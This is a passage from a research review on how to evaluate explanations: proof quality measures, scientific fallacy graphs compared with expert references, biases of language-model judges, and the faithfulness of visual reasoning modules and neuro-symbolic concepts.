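- Euclid multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list, adds 1, and takes a prime factor of the result. That factor can't be on the list.
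- Goldbach uses an infinite sequence of numbers, no two of which have a common prime factor.
- Furstenberg uses topology, a branch of mathematics that seems to have little to do with primes.

Measures based on the definitions and theorems behind each proof gave the order Nikolaou expected, with a rewritten version of Euclid's proof closest to the original, then Goldbach's proof, then Furstenberg's. Measures based on what a proof computes put Furstenberg's proof closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is. Given a finite list of primes, Furstenberg's proof produces the same missing prime as Euclid's. For 2, 3 and 5, both give 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31.

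Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. A student who knows no topology would find Furstenberg's proof very different, while someone who wants a method for finding new primes would gain nothing from it. Nikolaou therefore recommends reporting several distances. However, the expected order is Nikolaou's own judgment, and Nikolaou leaves ratings by other mathematicians to future work.

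### Which valid proof explains best?

Hilbert's question about simplicity matters more to someone who wants to understand a result. The usual measure of simplicity is the number of steps in a proof, though *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) also mentions the size of the formulas. It notes that the first proofs automated provers find are far from optimal by any such measure.

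Christian Alrabbaa and colleagues studied the problem for description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts in fields such as medicine. In *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures* (2021), they compare several measures:

- *Size* counts each statement in the proof once, however often later steps use it.
- *Tree size* counts a statement again each time the proof uses it.
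- *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps from a premise to the conclusion.

Tree size and depth are *recursive*, meaning you can calculate a proof's value from its last step and the values for the parts that lead to it. A program can therefore find the best proof of each intermediate statement and build up from there. If the number of possible steps is manageable, this takes polynomial time, so it remains practical as the problem grows.

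Choosing the smallest proof of each statement doesn't always give the smallest proof overall, because a longer proof of one statement may include a lemma that another part also needs. Finding the smallest proof is NP-complete even when there are only polynomially many steps to choose from. Size is therefore the hardest measure to optimize, although it is the one that favors reusing lemmas, as good textbooks do.

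There is little evidence that these measures predict understanding. In *In the Head of the Beholder* (2022), Alrabbaa and other colleagues varied the length and layout of proofs in a series of user studies. Most participants preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but this preference made no difference to how well they understood the proofs. Wang and colleagues likewise found that people's satisfaction with a graph didn't match how much it helped them.

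#### Shorter proofs and faithful structure

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a language model to shorten Lean proofs and uses Lean to check that each shorter version is still valid. It reduced the length of machine-written proofs by 87% on one benchmark of competition problems and by 57% on a harder one. This removes a lot of clutter, but the shortest proof can also be the least informative, because a single tactic that searches for the answer may replace ten lines that a person could have followed.

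*ProofFlow* (2025) aims for a formal proof with the same structure as the informal one. It first draws a graph of how the original steps depend on each other, then turns each step into a separate lemma. Its score combines whether the Lean code works, whether each step keeps its meaning, and whether the dependencies match. On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 out of 1, while translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123.

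This brings a reference graph back into the evaluation, so a valid formal proof that takes a different route would lose credit. The same penalty made EntailmentBank's single reference tree unfair, but it is justified here. If the aim is to find out whether a student's argument works, a correct proof of the same theorem by another method doesn't show whether that argument works.

#### Is validity enough?

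There is a good case for scoring proofs only on validity. Validity is objective, a machine can check it with little computation, and a system can't improve its score by writing in a style that judges like. A valid proof of the right statement, of any length, is enough for someone who only needs to rely on the theorem.

An explanation is meant to help someone understand, so a machine-checked proof is not enough. The 13 million lines about Fermat's theorem show that it is true, but they wouldn't help a student who asked why. Even Anthropic says a formal proof shouldn't replace one that people can understand.

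It is probably best to require validity first, then compare the valid proofs by how well people understand them. Size and depth are convenient for choosing which proofs to test, but the user studies don't support treating a shorter proof as a better explanation. Evaluators could test understanding directly by asking readers to find a missing step or say which premises the conclusion depends on.

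## Scientific argument graphs that differ from the human reference

A solver can't determine whether a health claim misuses the study it cites, because studies make a conclusion more or less likely rather than proving it, and a critic can object to the same claim on several grounds. Researchers have therefore returned to comparing explanations of such arguments with human references, and they use language models to judge the explanations that differ.

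Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, show why a single reference is a poor fit for scientific arguments. In one of their examples, a study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus hinders DNA repair, and the false claim was that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. Either *ambiguity* (the claim uses "spike protein" for two different things) or *false equivalence* (it assumes that the two proteins behave alike) explains the mistake. Their references are incomplete by design because they contain only the errors that professional fact-checkers wrote about. When annotators worked from the same fact-checks, their agreement on the type of error had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.520, and each annotator found an average of 72.5% of the errors in the merged reference.

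### Graphs of why a claim is wrong

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) compared human and model reasoning about 84 false claims of this kind. The claims come from MISSCIPLUS, a dataset that links each error to passages in the misused study and was introduced in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024). The human reference for each claim is the part of an expert review on the website HealthFeedback that explains the mismatch. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B received each claim and the full study, then gave a verdict and an explanation.

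GPT-5 converted every explanation that called the claim incorrect, whether a person or a model wrote it, into a graph with five kinds of node:

- the claim;
- the study's context, such as who took part;
- the study's findings;
- premises that explain how the claim departs from the evidence;
- fallacies, chosen from nine types such as "hasty generalization".

GPT-5 had to copy the text of the middle three word for word. Ghafoor and colleagues then split each graph into *subgraphs*, one for each fallacy and the reasoning behind it.

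A model's subgraph matches the reference if it has the same fallacy type as a human subgraph and its text is similar enough. The three models under test also judge similarity by scoring each pair of texts from 0 to 5, and a majority score of 3 is enough. The fallacy condition is strict, since it would reject "ambiguity" if the reference had "false equivalence", but the similarity condition is loose, since texts that differ in some important information get a 3 under the scoring guide.

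Only about 53 of the 369 model subgraphs matched, or 14%.

### Most of the unmatched reasoning passed a second check

Ghafoor and colleagues tested the other 316 subgraphs instead of counting them as wrong. They first checked whether each part was *grounded*, meaning that the cited study supports it. GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part and answered them twice, once from the part and once from the study. One of the paper's authors compared the answers, failed any part with even one mismatch, and then re-examined the failures by hand. The three models next rated each grounded subgraph from 0 to 2 for relevance to the claim and for sufficiency, meaning whether it justifies the verdict "incorrect". A subgraph had to score 2 on both to pass.

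| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subgraphs | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Matched the human reference (%) | 19.0 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Unmatched but accepted (%) | 62.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Unmatched and rejected (%) | 18.3 | 19.7 | 13.1 |

About 79% of the unmatched subgraphs passed the second check. Scoring against the reference alone would have marked 81% to 90% of each model's reasoning as wrong, while the second check rejected only 13% to 20%. GPT-5 led on matches, but Claude led on accepted reasoning. Claude's lead may come from easier claims, because it labeled only 45% of the claims as incorrect, compared with about 74% for the other models. Taking the best match among several references, as R4C does, might recover some of the unmatched reasoning, but this would require several expert reviews of each claim.

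Some accepted subgraphs add to the reference rather than offer an alternative to it. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert's only objection was hasty generalization. A model made the same objection and added the "fallacy of exclusion", which means leaving out important information. The second objection was accepted, but Glockner and colleagues note that the fallacy of exclusion could in theory apply to every error in their dataset, since each claim ignores something in its study. A valid objection of this kind may therefore be weak evidence that the model understood the study.

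The second check also seems lenient. The author re-examined only the parts that had failed, so the review could correct wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. The review raised the share of subgraphs counted as unmatched and grounded by 12 points for GPT-5, 13 for Claude and 32 for Qwen, according to the paper's results table, though the paper's discussion of its limitations gives a range of 5 to 19 points. The author also knew which model had written each explanation.

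The judges gave 286 of the 290 grounded subgraphs a 2 for relevance, so that rating ruled out almost none of them. Their instructions gave "incorrect" as the correct verdict in every case, which may have made the arguments for it look stronger. The judges were also the models under test, and the study doesn't compare their relevance and sufficiency ratings with experts' ratings.

The models' results without the study give another reason to doubt that these graphs show how they reached their verdicts. Every claim in the test is false, and GPT-5 called 75% of them incorrect when it had the full study and 85% when it had no study. The other two models also did better without the study. A model could therefore do well by rejecting health claims in general or by recalling the published fact-checks, then write a well-grounded explanation for a verdict it would have given anyway.

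### Trees of deduction, induction and abduction

A benchmark can also do without a reference graph and have judges rate every step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCHE*, ask a model to read the introduction of a scientific paper, along with points from the abstracts it cites, and extract the reasoning that leads to the paper's main idea. The result is a tree whose steps belong to three types:

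- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. The library closes on Sundays and today is Sunday, so it is closed.
- *Induction* generalizes from cases. The library was closed on each of the last ten Sundays, so it closes on Sundays.
- *Abduction* proposes an explanation. The library's lights are off, and they are off when it is closed, so it is probably closed.

Each type of step needs its own combination of premises. A deduction, for instance, must have one premise labeled as a rule and one labeled as a case. The benchmark has two scores:

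reasoning edge accuracy = correct steps / all steps attempted

entity coverage = core entities that appear in correct steps / all core entities

The core entities are typically eight to ten concepts, methods or phenomena that the model o3 picks from the introduction. A program first marks a step as incorrect if it has the wrong combination of labels. Three language models then vote on whether the conclusion of each remaining step follows.

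Li and colleagues tested ten models on 70 articles from *Nature Communications*. Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode had the highest edge accuracy, at 41.4%, with 54.1% coverage. Claude Opus 4 had the highest coverage, at 69.7%, but an edge accuracy of only 24.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that current models lack a genuine grasp of reasoning.

The results don't justify such a strong conclusion, because much of the low accuracy comes from labeling errors. Grok 3 had an overall edge accuracy of 33.1%, but among its correctly labeled steps the judges accepted 74% of the deductions, 78% of the inductions and 87% of the abductions. At least about half of its steps must therefore have broken the labeling rules. In the last step of the paper's example of a bad tree, the premises are that the world needs new ways to capture carbon, that seawater holds a lot of it, and that solar-powered devices can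 convert it. The conclusion is that such devices are worth developing for use in seawater. Most readers could follow this argument, but the step fails because all three premises are labeled "case" and none is labeled "rule".

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are also weak evidence about current ones.

### Valid form and valid reasoning

*PEARL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. A graph is *structurally admissible* if it uses only the permitted labels, joins nodes that exist, combines its premises properly and leads to a single conclusion. It is *semantically valid* if it gets full marks for edge accuracy and content coverage. The PEARL program first repairs a graph's form by fixed rules and records each change. It then uses the judges' objections to repair individual steps and the final conclusion, and the judges score the result again.

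The test used 350 graphs that five newer models produced for ARCHE's articles. After a first round of structural repair, none was semantically valid, and average edge accuracy was 0.339. After PEARL's repairs, 300 were valid, and average edge accuracy was 0.906. The low accuracy after structural repair alone suggests that fixing a graph's form does little to improve its reasoning.

The final figure is harder to interpret because the repairs respond to objections from the same kind of judge that awards the final score. A graph's score can therefore rise because the graph got better or because it avoids what the judges tend to reject. MiniCheck, a separate program that tests whether the sentences a graph cites support its nodes, provides some evidence on this. It found support for 58% of nodes before the semantic repairs and 56% after them. Su and colleagues warn that the two figures cover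 different sets of nodes, and MiniCheck doesn't test the steps between nodes. Still, the judges' approval nearly tripled while support from the sources stayed about the same.

### A language model as a checker of form

Language models can find structural errors too, but they are less reliable than a simple program. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts and made defective copies with one error each. They removed a required field, gave two items the same identifier, added a link to an item that didn't exist, or made the argument circular. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed 404 defective graphs and the 112 originals three times each.

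The model caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of the three reviews. It also objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical reviews for 6.2% of the correct graphs. One cause was *exceptions*, premises that block an argument, such as "unless there is a book fair" in an argument that the library closes on Sundays. The model sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument it blocks, although its instructions explained the convention.

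Wrongly flagging about 10% of correct graphs matters more when most graphs are correct. If 100 out of 1,000 graphs had defects, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about 97 of them and about 88 of the 900 correct graphs, so nearly half of its objections would be wrong. An ordinary program made no errors on the test graphs and took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds. The program's perfect score was guaranteed because the test includes only defects it can detect, but a program that checks for circular arguments does find all of them.

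Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose checking in layers. A program checks the form of every graph, a solver tests whether the main claim survives the objections to it, and a language model reviews only what these can't decide. People settle the remaining cases. The proposal is sensible, although they haven't yet built the solver layer. It would also miss violations of any rule that nobody wrote down. Their own format didn't list the permitted types of argument, and when the same model generated graphs for the 112 texts, 24 of the graphs contained a type that doesn't exist.

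The experiment says little about how well a model judges relevance or sufficiency, because every planted defect was one of form.

### Taking away parts of the reference

How far a model's graph differs from the reference also depends on how much of the reference the model receives. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* with 2,417 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In their graphs, each node is a smaller question with its answer and evidence, and an edge means that one answer is needed to find the next. The researchers always gave the models the main question and the paragraphs, but withdrew the rest of the reference in stages. The table shows how often two models fully matched the reference.

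| Also given to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Llama's most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller questions, answers and evidence | 98.6 | 77.8 | An edge that skips a step (19.2%) |
| Smaller questions only | 49.4 | 31.3 | Wrong answer and wrong evidence (23.7%) |
| Nothing | 48.5 | 29.0 | Too few steps (34.7%) |

Strong models can connect steps correctly when they are given the steps. When they have to fill in the content, most errors are in the answers and evidence. When they also have to choose the steps, Llama's most common error is leaving some out. The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because in the last row a longer path can count in place of a direct edge.

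"Too few steps" means fewer than the reference has, which isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have several valid graphs and that their matching can't recognize them all. The score also depends heavily on how they match steps. A program pairs two questions if their similarity is above a threshold. The share of reference steps found, averaged over nine models, was 91% at a threshold of 0.75 and 50% at 0.95. At the threshold used in the main results, using another program to measure similarity lowered the share from 84% to 52%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the method is better for comparing models than for estimating how much of their reasoning is right. The 14% match rate in *Beyond Verdicts* probably depends on its own cutoff in a similar way, but the paper gives results for only one cutoff.

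The example in a prompt can affect the graphs a model produces. The small model Qwen3-8B produced disconnected graphs 47% of the time when its instructions included a sample graph whose final question had no incoming edge. With a different sample, this fell to 1%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether departures from the reference do any harm, and their results suggest that it depends on how the graph is used. They answered the questions using 446 graphs in which Llama had drawn valid but different edges, instead of the reference graphs. When a method calculated each answer from the answers before it, the F1 score for final answers fell from 0.657 to 0.599. When the graph was just extra text in the prompt, the score fell only from 0.622 to 0.620.

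### Judges that share errors and accept too much

*Beyond Verdicts*, ARCHE and PEARL all depend on language models as judges, and LogicGraph found such judges less accurate than a solver even when they could consult reference proofs. The first two use panels of three in the hope that one judge's errors will be outvoted. This works only if the judges make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and calculated how many independent judges they were worth:

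effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in a different task, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. If the errors of the three judges in *Beyond Verdicts* were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

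A panel that includes the models under test also has the problem of *self-preference*. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks in which a program can verify each criterion. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if they had written it themselves. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Hiding the author's name doesn't help much either. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%.

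The most serious concern for *Beyond Verdicts* is that judges may accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' computer programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how far the results in *Beyond Verdicts* could be off. If *g* is the share of subgraphs that are really acceptable, then:

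share accepted = g × (valid ones accepted) + (1 − g) × (invalid ones accepted)

The judges accepted 251 of the 290 grounded subgraphs, or 87%. If they accepted 96% of the valid subgraphs and 75% of the invalid ones, the share that was valid, *g*, would be only about 55%. If they accepted only half of the invalid ones, *g* would be about 80%. These rates come from older models and a different task, so neither figure is a corrected estimate. But even at 55%, about half of the unmatched subgraphs would be acceptable, and a score based only on the reference would still be much too low.

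### Can experts calibrate the judges?

The usual reply is that a biased judge is still useful if you know how biased it is. Jain and colleagues applied the formula above, estimating each judge's error rates from human labels for the output of five models. Their estimates of the share of valid feedback were then off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family, and reports that this also improves the judge's accuracy.

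The method used by Jain and colleagues corrects the average estimate of how many of a model's subgraphs are sound, but it doesn't identify which ones, so a reader can't use it to check a single explanation. It also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every model's output, which is false if the judge favors its own model's output. The labels also take a long time to produce, since annotating five more models took about 200 hours.

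Some model judges need little correction. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for responding to cyberattacks, a security expert graded a sample of the same work without seeing the judges' scores. The expert and the judges agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.94, and no judge noticeably favored its own model family. They all followed a detailed list of what to look for. Judging a line of reasoning seems to be harder. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had experts and a model rate how well AI agents designed experiments to tell hypotheses apart. The two experts' ratings correlated at 0.727 with each other, but only at 0.407 and 0.535 with the model's. The sample had only 60 records, so the real gap could be smaller.

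Calibration also can't be more precise than the experts it relies on. Expert agreement on types of fallacy has an alpha of 0.520, so a judge that disagrees with one expert may agree with another. Experts may agree more often on whether a subgraph is sufficient, which is a simpler question than which fallacy it shows. The next step for *Beyond Verdicts* would be to have several experts rate a sample of the unmatched subgraphs, with some deliberately broken ones mixed in, to measure how often the judges reject bad reasoning.

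## Visual reasoning programs and the meaning of their symbols

A system can answer a question about a picture by turning the question into a short program and running it on the picture. It then gives the record of the run as its explanation. The record shows which steps the system took and in what order, but not whether the step named "find the apple" finds apples.

### From a question to a program

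Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, built a dataset of 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs, each with its own program. The photographs already had scene graphs. Software filled question patterns with items from these graphs and produced the matching program at the same time. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program is:

select: table → filter: white → relate (subject, on): apple → query: color

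It finds the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and reads off the color.

A *neural module network* runs such a program with a trained neural component, or *module*, for each operation. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example "All the dogs are black", which becomes:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

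The find module gives each candidate box in the picture a probability of containing a dog. The filter module should keep only the boxes with black dogs, and the program then compares the two counts. The modules typically learn from final answers alone, so the training data doesn't mark where the dogs are.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which needs no training of its own. The language model GPT-3 receives a few sample programs and writes a new one for each question, without access to the picture. The program can call 20 modules, some of which are existing vision models and others ordinary code for jobs such as cropping and counting.

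In one example, VisProg has to answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets. It locates the people, crops the area on one side of them, and uses a question-answering model to check whether that area contains a small truck. It then shows the input and output of every step on a page that Gupta and Kembhavi call a "visual rationale", so that a user can check the logic and find where a mistake came from.

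### Two correct programs and three scores

Suppose a photograph shows a large red apple on a white table and a small green apple on a brown table. The apple question has at least two correct programs:

- *Table first* is GQA's program. It finds the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and names the color.
- *Apple first* finds the apples, finds the white tables, keeps the apples that are on those tables and names the color.

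A third program, *largest apple*, finds the apples, keeps the largest and names its color. The program is wrong, but it also answers "red". The table-first program gives the same answer when a faulty module returns only the white table instead of both tables.

| Explanation | Same program as the reference? | Right answer? | Every step's output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
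| Apple first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest apple | No | Yes | Yes |
| Table first, faulty module | Yes | Yes | No |

Under exact match, the apple-first program counts as wrong, although it would give the same answer as the reference on any picture. A program can also count as wrong for using different names. *Curriculum Learning for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) counts 124 distinct modules in GQA's programs and merges the more specific ones into general ones. VisProg has its own modules, so its programs can't match GQA's word for word. *TroVE* (2024) attempted GQA questions with three of VisProg's main actions and left out six others, partly because they might be tailored to GQA. The set of valid programs therefore depends on the available modules as well as the question.

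The largest-apple program passes a test that only compares answers, but it is right only because the red apple happens to be bigger. Luck can account for many correct answers. A model that never received the pictures got 42.1% of GQA's questions right, compared with 54.1% for the strong models of 2019 and 89.3% for people. Testing a program on more pictures makes it harder to pass by luck. If the largest-apple program were right on 80% of pictures, it would have about an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests. These tests could require little computation with GQA's scene graphs, which list each picture's contents, because a program can run on them without neural modules.

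Checking the output of each step exposes the faulty module but not the error in the largest-apple program, where every step works as named but the program answers a different question from the one asked. This check also needs annotations for the steps that the system actually takes. For example, a list of the tables in the picture can't be used to check a step that finds apples.

Some researchers need only a looser test. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write VisProg programs for GQA and two other tasks, then kept those that compiled as training data. This is a practical way to collect programs, but the largest-apple program would also pass this test, because it would compile.

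### Do modules do what their names say?

Subramanian and colleagues tested modules on NLVR2, a dataset in which a system decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. They gave the networks the reference programs, so a badly written program could not lower the score. Experts annotated 536 examples with the boxes that each module should return, such as a box around every dog for find[dogs].

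The networks choose from boxes proposed by an object detector, which rarely coincide with hand-annotated ones, so two boxes count as aligned if their intersection over union is above 0.5. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Subramanian and colleagues compare the selected boxes with the annotated ones and call the resulting F1 score *module-wise faithfulness*.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Module-wise faithfulness (F1) |
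|---|---|---|
| Count module with access to visual features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter trained on boxes first | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with irrelevant words also hidden | 68.7 | 0.47 |
| Highest score the detector's boxes allow | | 0.89 |

The most accurate network has the least faithful modules. Its `count` module receives the visual features of the boxes, so it can learn to do what `find` and `filter` are meant to do. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` still returned the right number, three. A `count` module that only adds up probabilities has to rely on the earlier modules. This makes the earlier modules more faithful but lowers accuracy by almost three points.

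Subramanian and colleagues also supervised the find and filter modules directly. They first trained them on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using annotated boxes to show which objects to return. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 and left accuracy unchanged.

Hiding irrelevant words addressed another problem: a language model's representation of a word also contains information about neighboring words. In a sentence about llamas eating, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. With both changes, the score for find rose from 0.31 to 0.52. The score for relocate, which moves from an object to something related, such as its tongue, rose only from 0.19 to 0.21.

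A module can score low because it does the job in its name badly or because it does a different job. In the best network, find scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data. If a module detects safety pins but misses many of them, it is inaccurate, but its name still describes its job. If find[dogs] returns only the black dogs, its name is misleading. Both errors lower the F1 score, which doesn't distinguish between them.

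Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human references is weaker here than for most explanations. The annotations test whether a module's output fits its name, and people's understanding of the name is the right standard for that. But correct outputs don't prove that later modules use them. A count module with access to the picture could produce its count without using the boxes, even if the boxes are perfect. A researcher could test this by changing the boxes and checking whether the count changes.

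More faithful modules don't necessarily make a network better at new problems. On pictures, the least faithful network tended to perform best on new kinds of program, but on questions about written passages, more faithful networks did better. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than", supervising the modules raised the F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3.

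### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Fixed logical rules don't prevent these problems, even though they leave less for the network to learn, as Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They study systems in which a neural network translates the input into *concepts*, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive the answer from those concepts. The training data usually contains only inputs and answers. A *reasoning shortcut* is a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the concepts the wrong meanings.

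In their example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A system that labels pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should. Its explanation, that it stopped for a red light, fits the rule and the correct action, but the picture may contain no red light. If an ambulance reuses the same concepts under a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive into pedestrians.

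Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a smaller example with handwritten digits. A system reads two images separately and adds the results. It has two training examples:

- images of 4 and 5, with the answer 9
- images of 3 and 2, with the answer 5

The system could learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would then explain its answer for images of 4 and 5 as 3 + 6 = 9, and its answer for images of 3 and 2 as 1 + 4 = 5. The arithmetic is valid and both answers are right, but the system has misread every digit. The mistake shows up only with a new pair, such as 4 and 2, for which it would answer 7 instead of 6.

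The number of readings that fit the training data is:

N = number of mappings α such that rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every training example g

Here g is the true set of concepts in an example, and α gives the concepts that the system reads instead. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so N is 10 × 6 = 60. Only one of the 60 readings is correct. More information in the training data reduces the number:

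| Training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| Sums, products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues say that the sums and products together leave only the correct reading. With these two examples, four readings remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.

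### What rules shortcuts out

Whether shortcuts are possible depends on the rules, the training examples, what the training rewards, and the design of the network. Under some conditions, correct answers do guarantee correct concepts:

- *Each answer has only one possible cause.* For two yes-or-no concepts A and B, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule 2A + B gives a different number for each combination. If the training data covers all four, the system can't get the answers right with the wrong concepts. The rule "A or B" doesn't have this property, since three combinations give "yes".
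- *One network reads each input separately, and repeated inputs give distinct answers.* Adding digits meets this condition, because two 4s make 8 and no other repeated digit does. The training data has to include enough combinations, which the two examples above do not. The rule "exactly one of these two bits is 1" fails the condition, because reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 leaves all the answers unchanged.
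- *The training data labels the concepts themselves.* In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of system on digit sums, using every possible pair of digits, and kept the runs with nearly perfect results. When the network read both digits together, 83% to 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut, depending on the system, but none had when it read the digits separately.

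When the training data included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with even digits and eight with odd ones, the systems failed to learn the correct concepts even when they read each digit separately. Their F1 scores were between 85 and 99 out of 100 for answers but below 1 for concepts. The researchers then labeled some concepts, required the network to reconstruct the image, and encouraged it to use the full range of concepts. No single measure worked for all three systems, and combining them raised the concept score to 96 and 99 for two systems but only to 47 for the third.

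Concept labels can also make the answers slightly worse. On real driving scenes, adding them lowered one system's action score from 71.4 to 68.2 but raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5.

### The rsbench results

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected tasks with known shortcuts into a benchmark called rsbench. It compares a system's concepts with annotated ones and also measures *collapse*, the tendency to use too few concepts:

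collapse = 1 − concept values the system uses / all concept values

A system that reads the ten digits as only four numbers has a collapse of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Collapse doesn't detect swaps, because a system that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still uses both numbers.

The benchmark can also count shortcuts before anyone trains a system. For three yes-or-no concepts and a full training set, it gives 6 for the rule "all three are true" and 24 for the rule "an odd number are true". These figures appear to include the correct reading. Three concepts can be ordered in 6 ways, including the original order, and both rules give the same answer for every order. The second rule also gives the same answer if the system swaps true and false for any two concepts, which multiplies the count by four.

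The table shows F1 scores for two neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN).

| Task | DeepProbLog, answers | DeepProbLog, concepts | LTN, answers | LTN, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums with limited pairs | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Patterns of shapes and colors | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Artificial driving scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the driving systems with an ambulance rule like the one above. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and LTN's from 0.82 to 0.72, as expected if their concepts had the wrong meanings. But the answer score of a system based on CLIP, a general model of images and text, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, even though its concept score was 0.43. CLIP doesn't output concepts, so the researchers had to extract them from its internal state, which can add noise. Concept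 scores are therefore hard to compare between systems that output concepts and those that don't.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm to someone who only needs correct answers under familiar conditions. Shortcuts do matter to anyone who wants to reuse the concepts or rely on the explanation.

### Is the program the model's reasoning?

Xue and colleagues claim that a symbol explanation reflects the model's process because the deduction produces the answer. This is true for steps that run ordinary code, since a function that counts boxes does count them, but it isn't true in general for steps that run neural networks. The most accurate network that Subramanian and colleagues tested ran its program exactly, but its modules had a faithfulness score of only 0.11. The systems with shortcuts also followed their rules correctly, even though their symbols didn't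 have their intended meanings.

VisProg is less exposed to this problem. Its vision models were already trained for their individual tasks, and VisProg doesn't train them further, so one module can't start doing another's task. The problem could return if a later system trained the modules only on final answers.

Even without training, a VisProg program could pass the whole apple question to the question-answering module in a single step. The record would be accurate and the answer might be right, but the record would not explain how the system reached the answer. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar trade-off on written passages. Adding a module that extracts the answer directly raised the F1 score for answers from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the error in the modules' outputs from 6.9 to 9.5.

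Large pretrained models may ground simple concepts better. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect that matching huge numbers of images with captions forces a model to distinguish basic properties such as color and shape. But they also cite 2025 studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. In one study they describe, language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task, and reached high accuracy with symbols that did not correspond properly to the input. The study's term for these is "symbol hallucinations".

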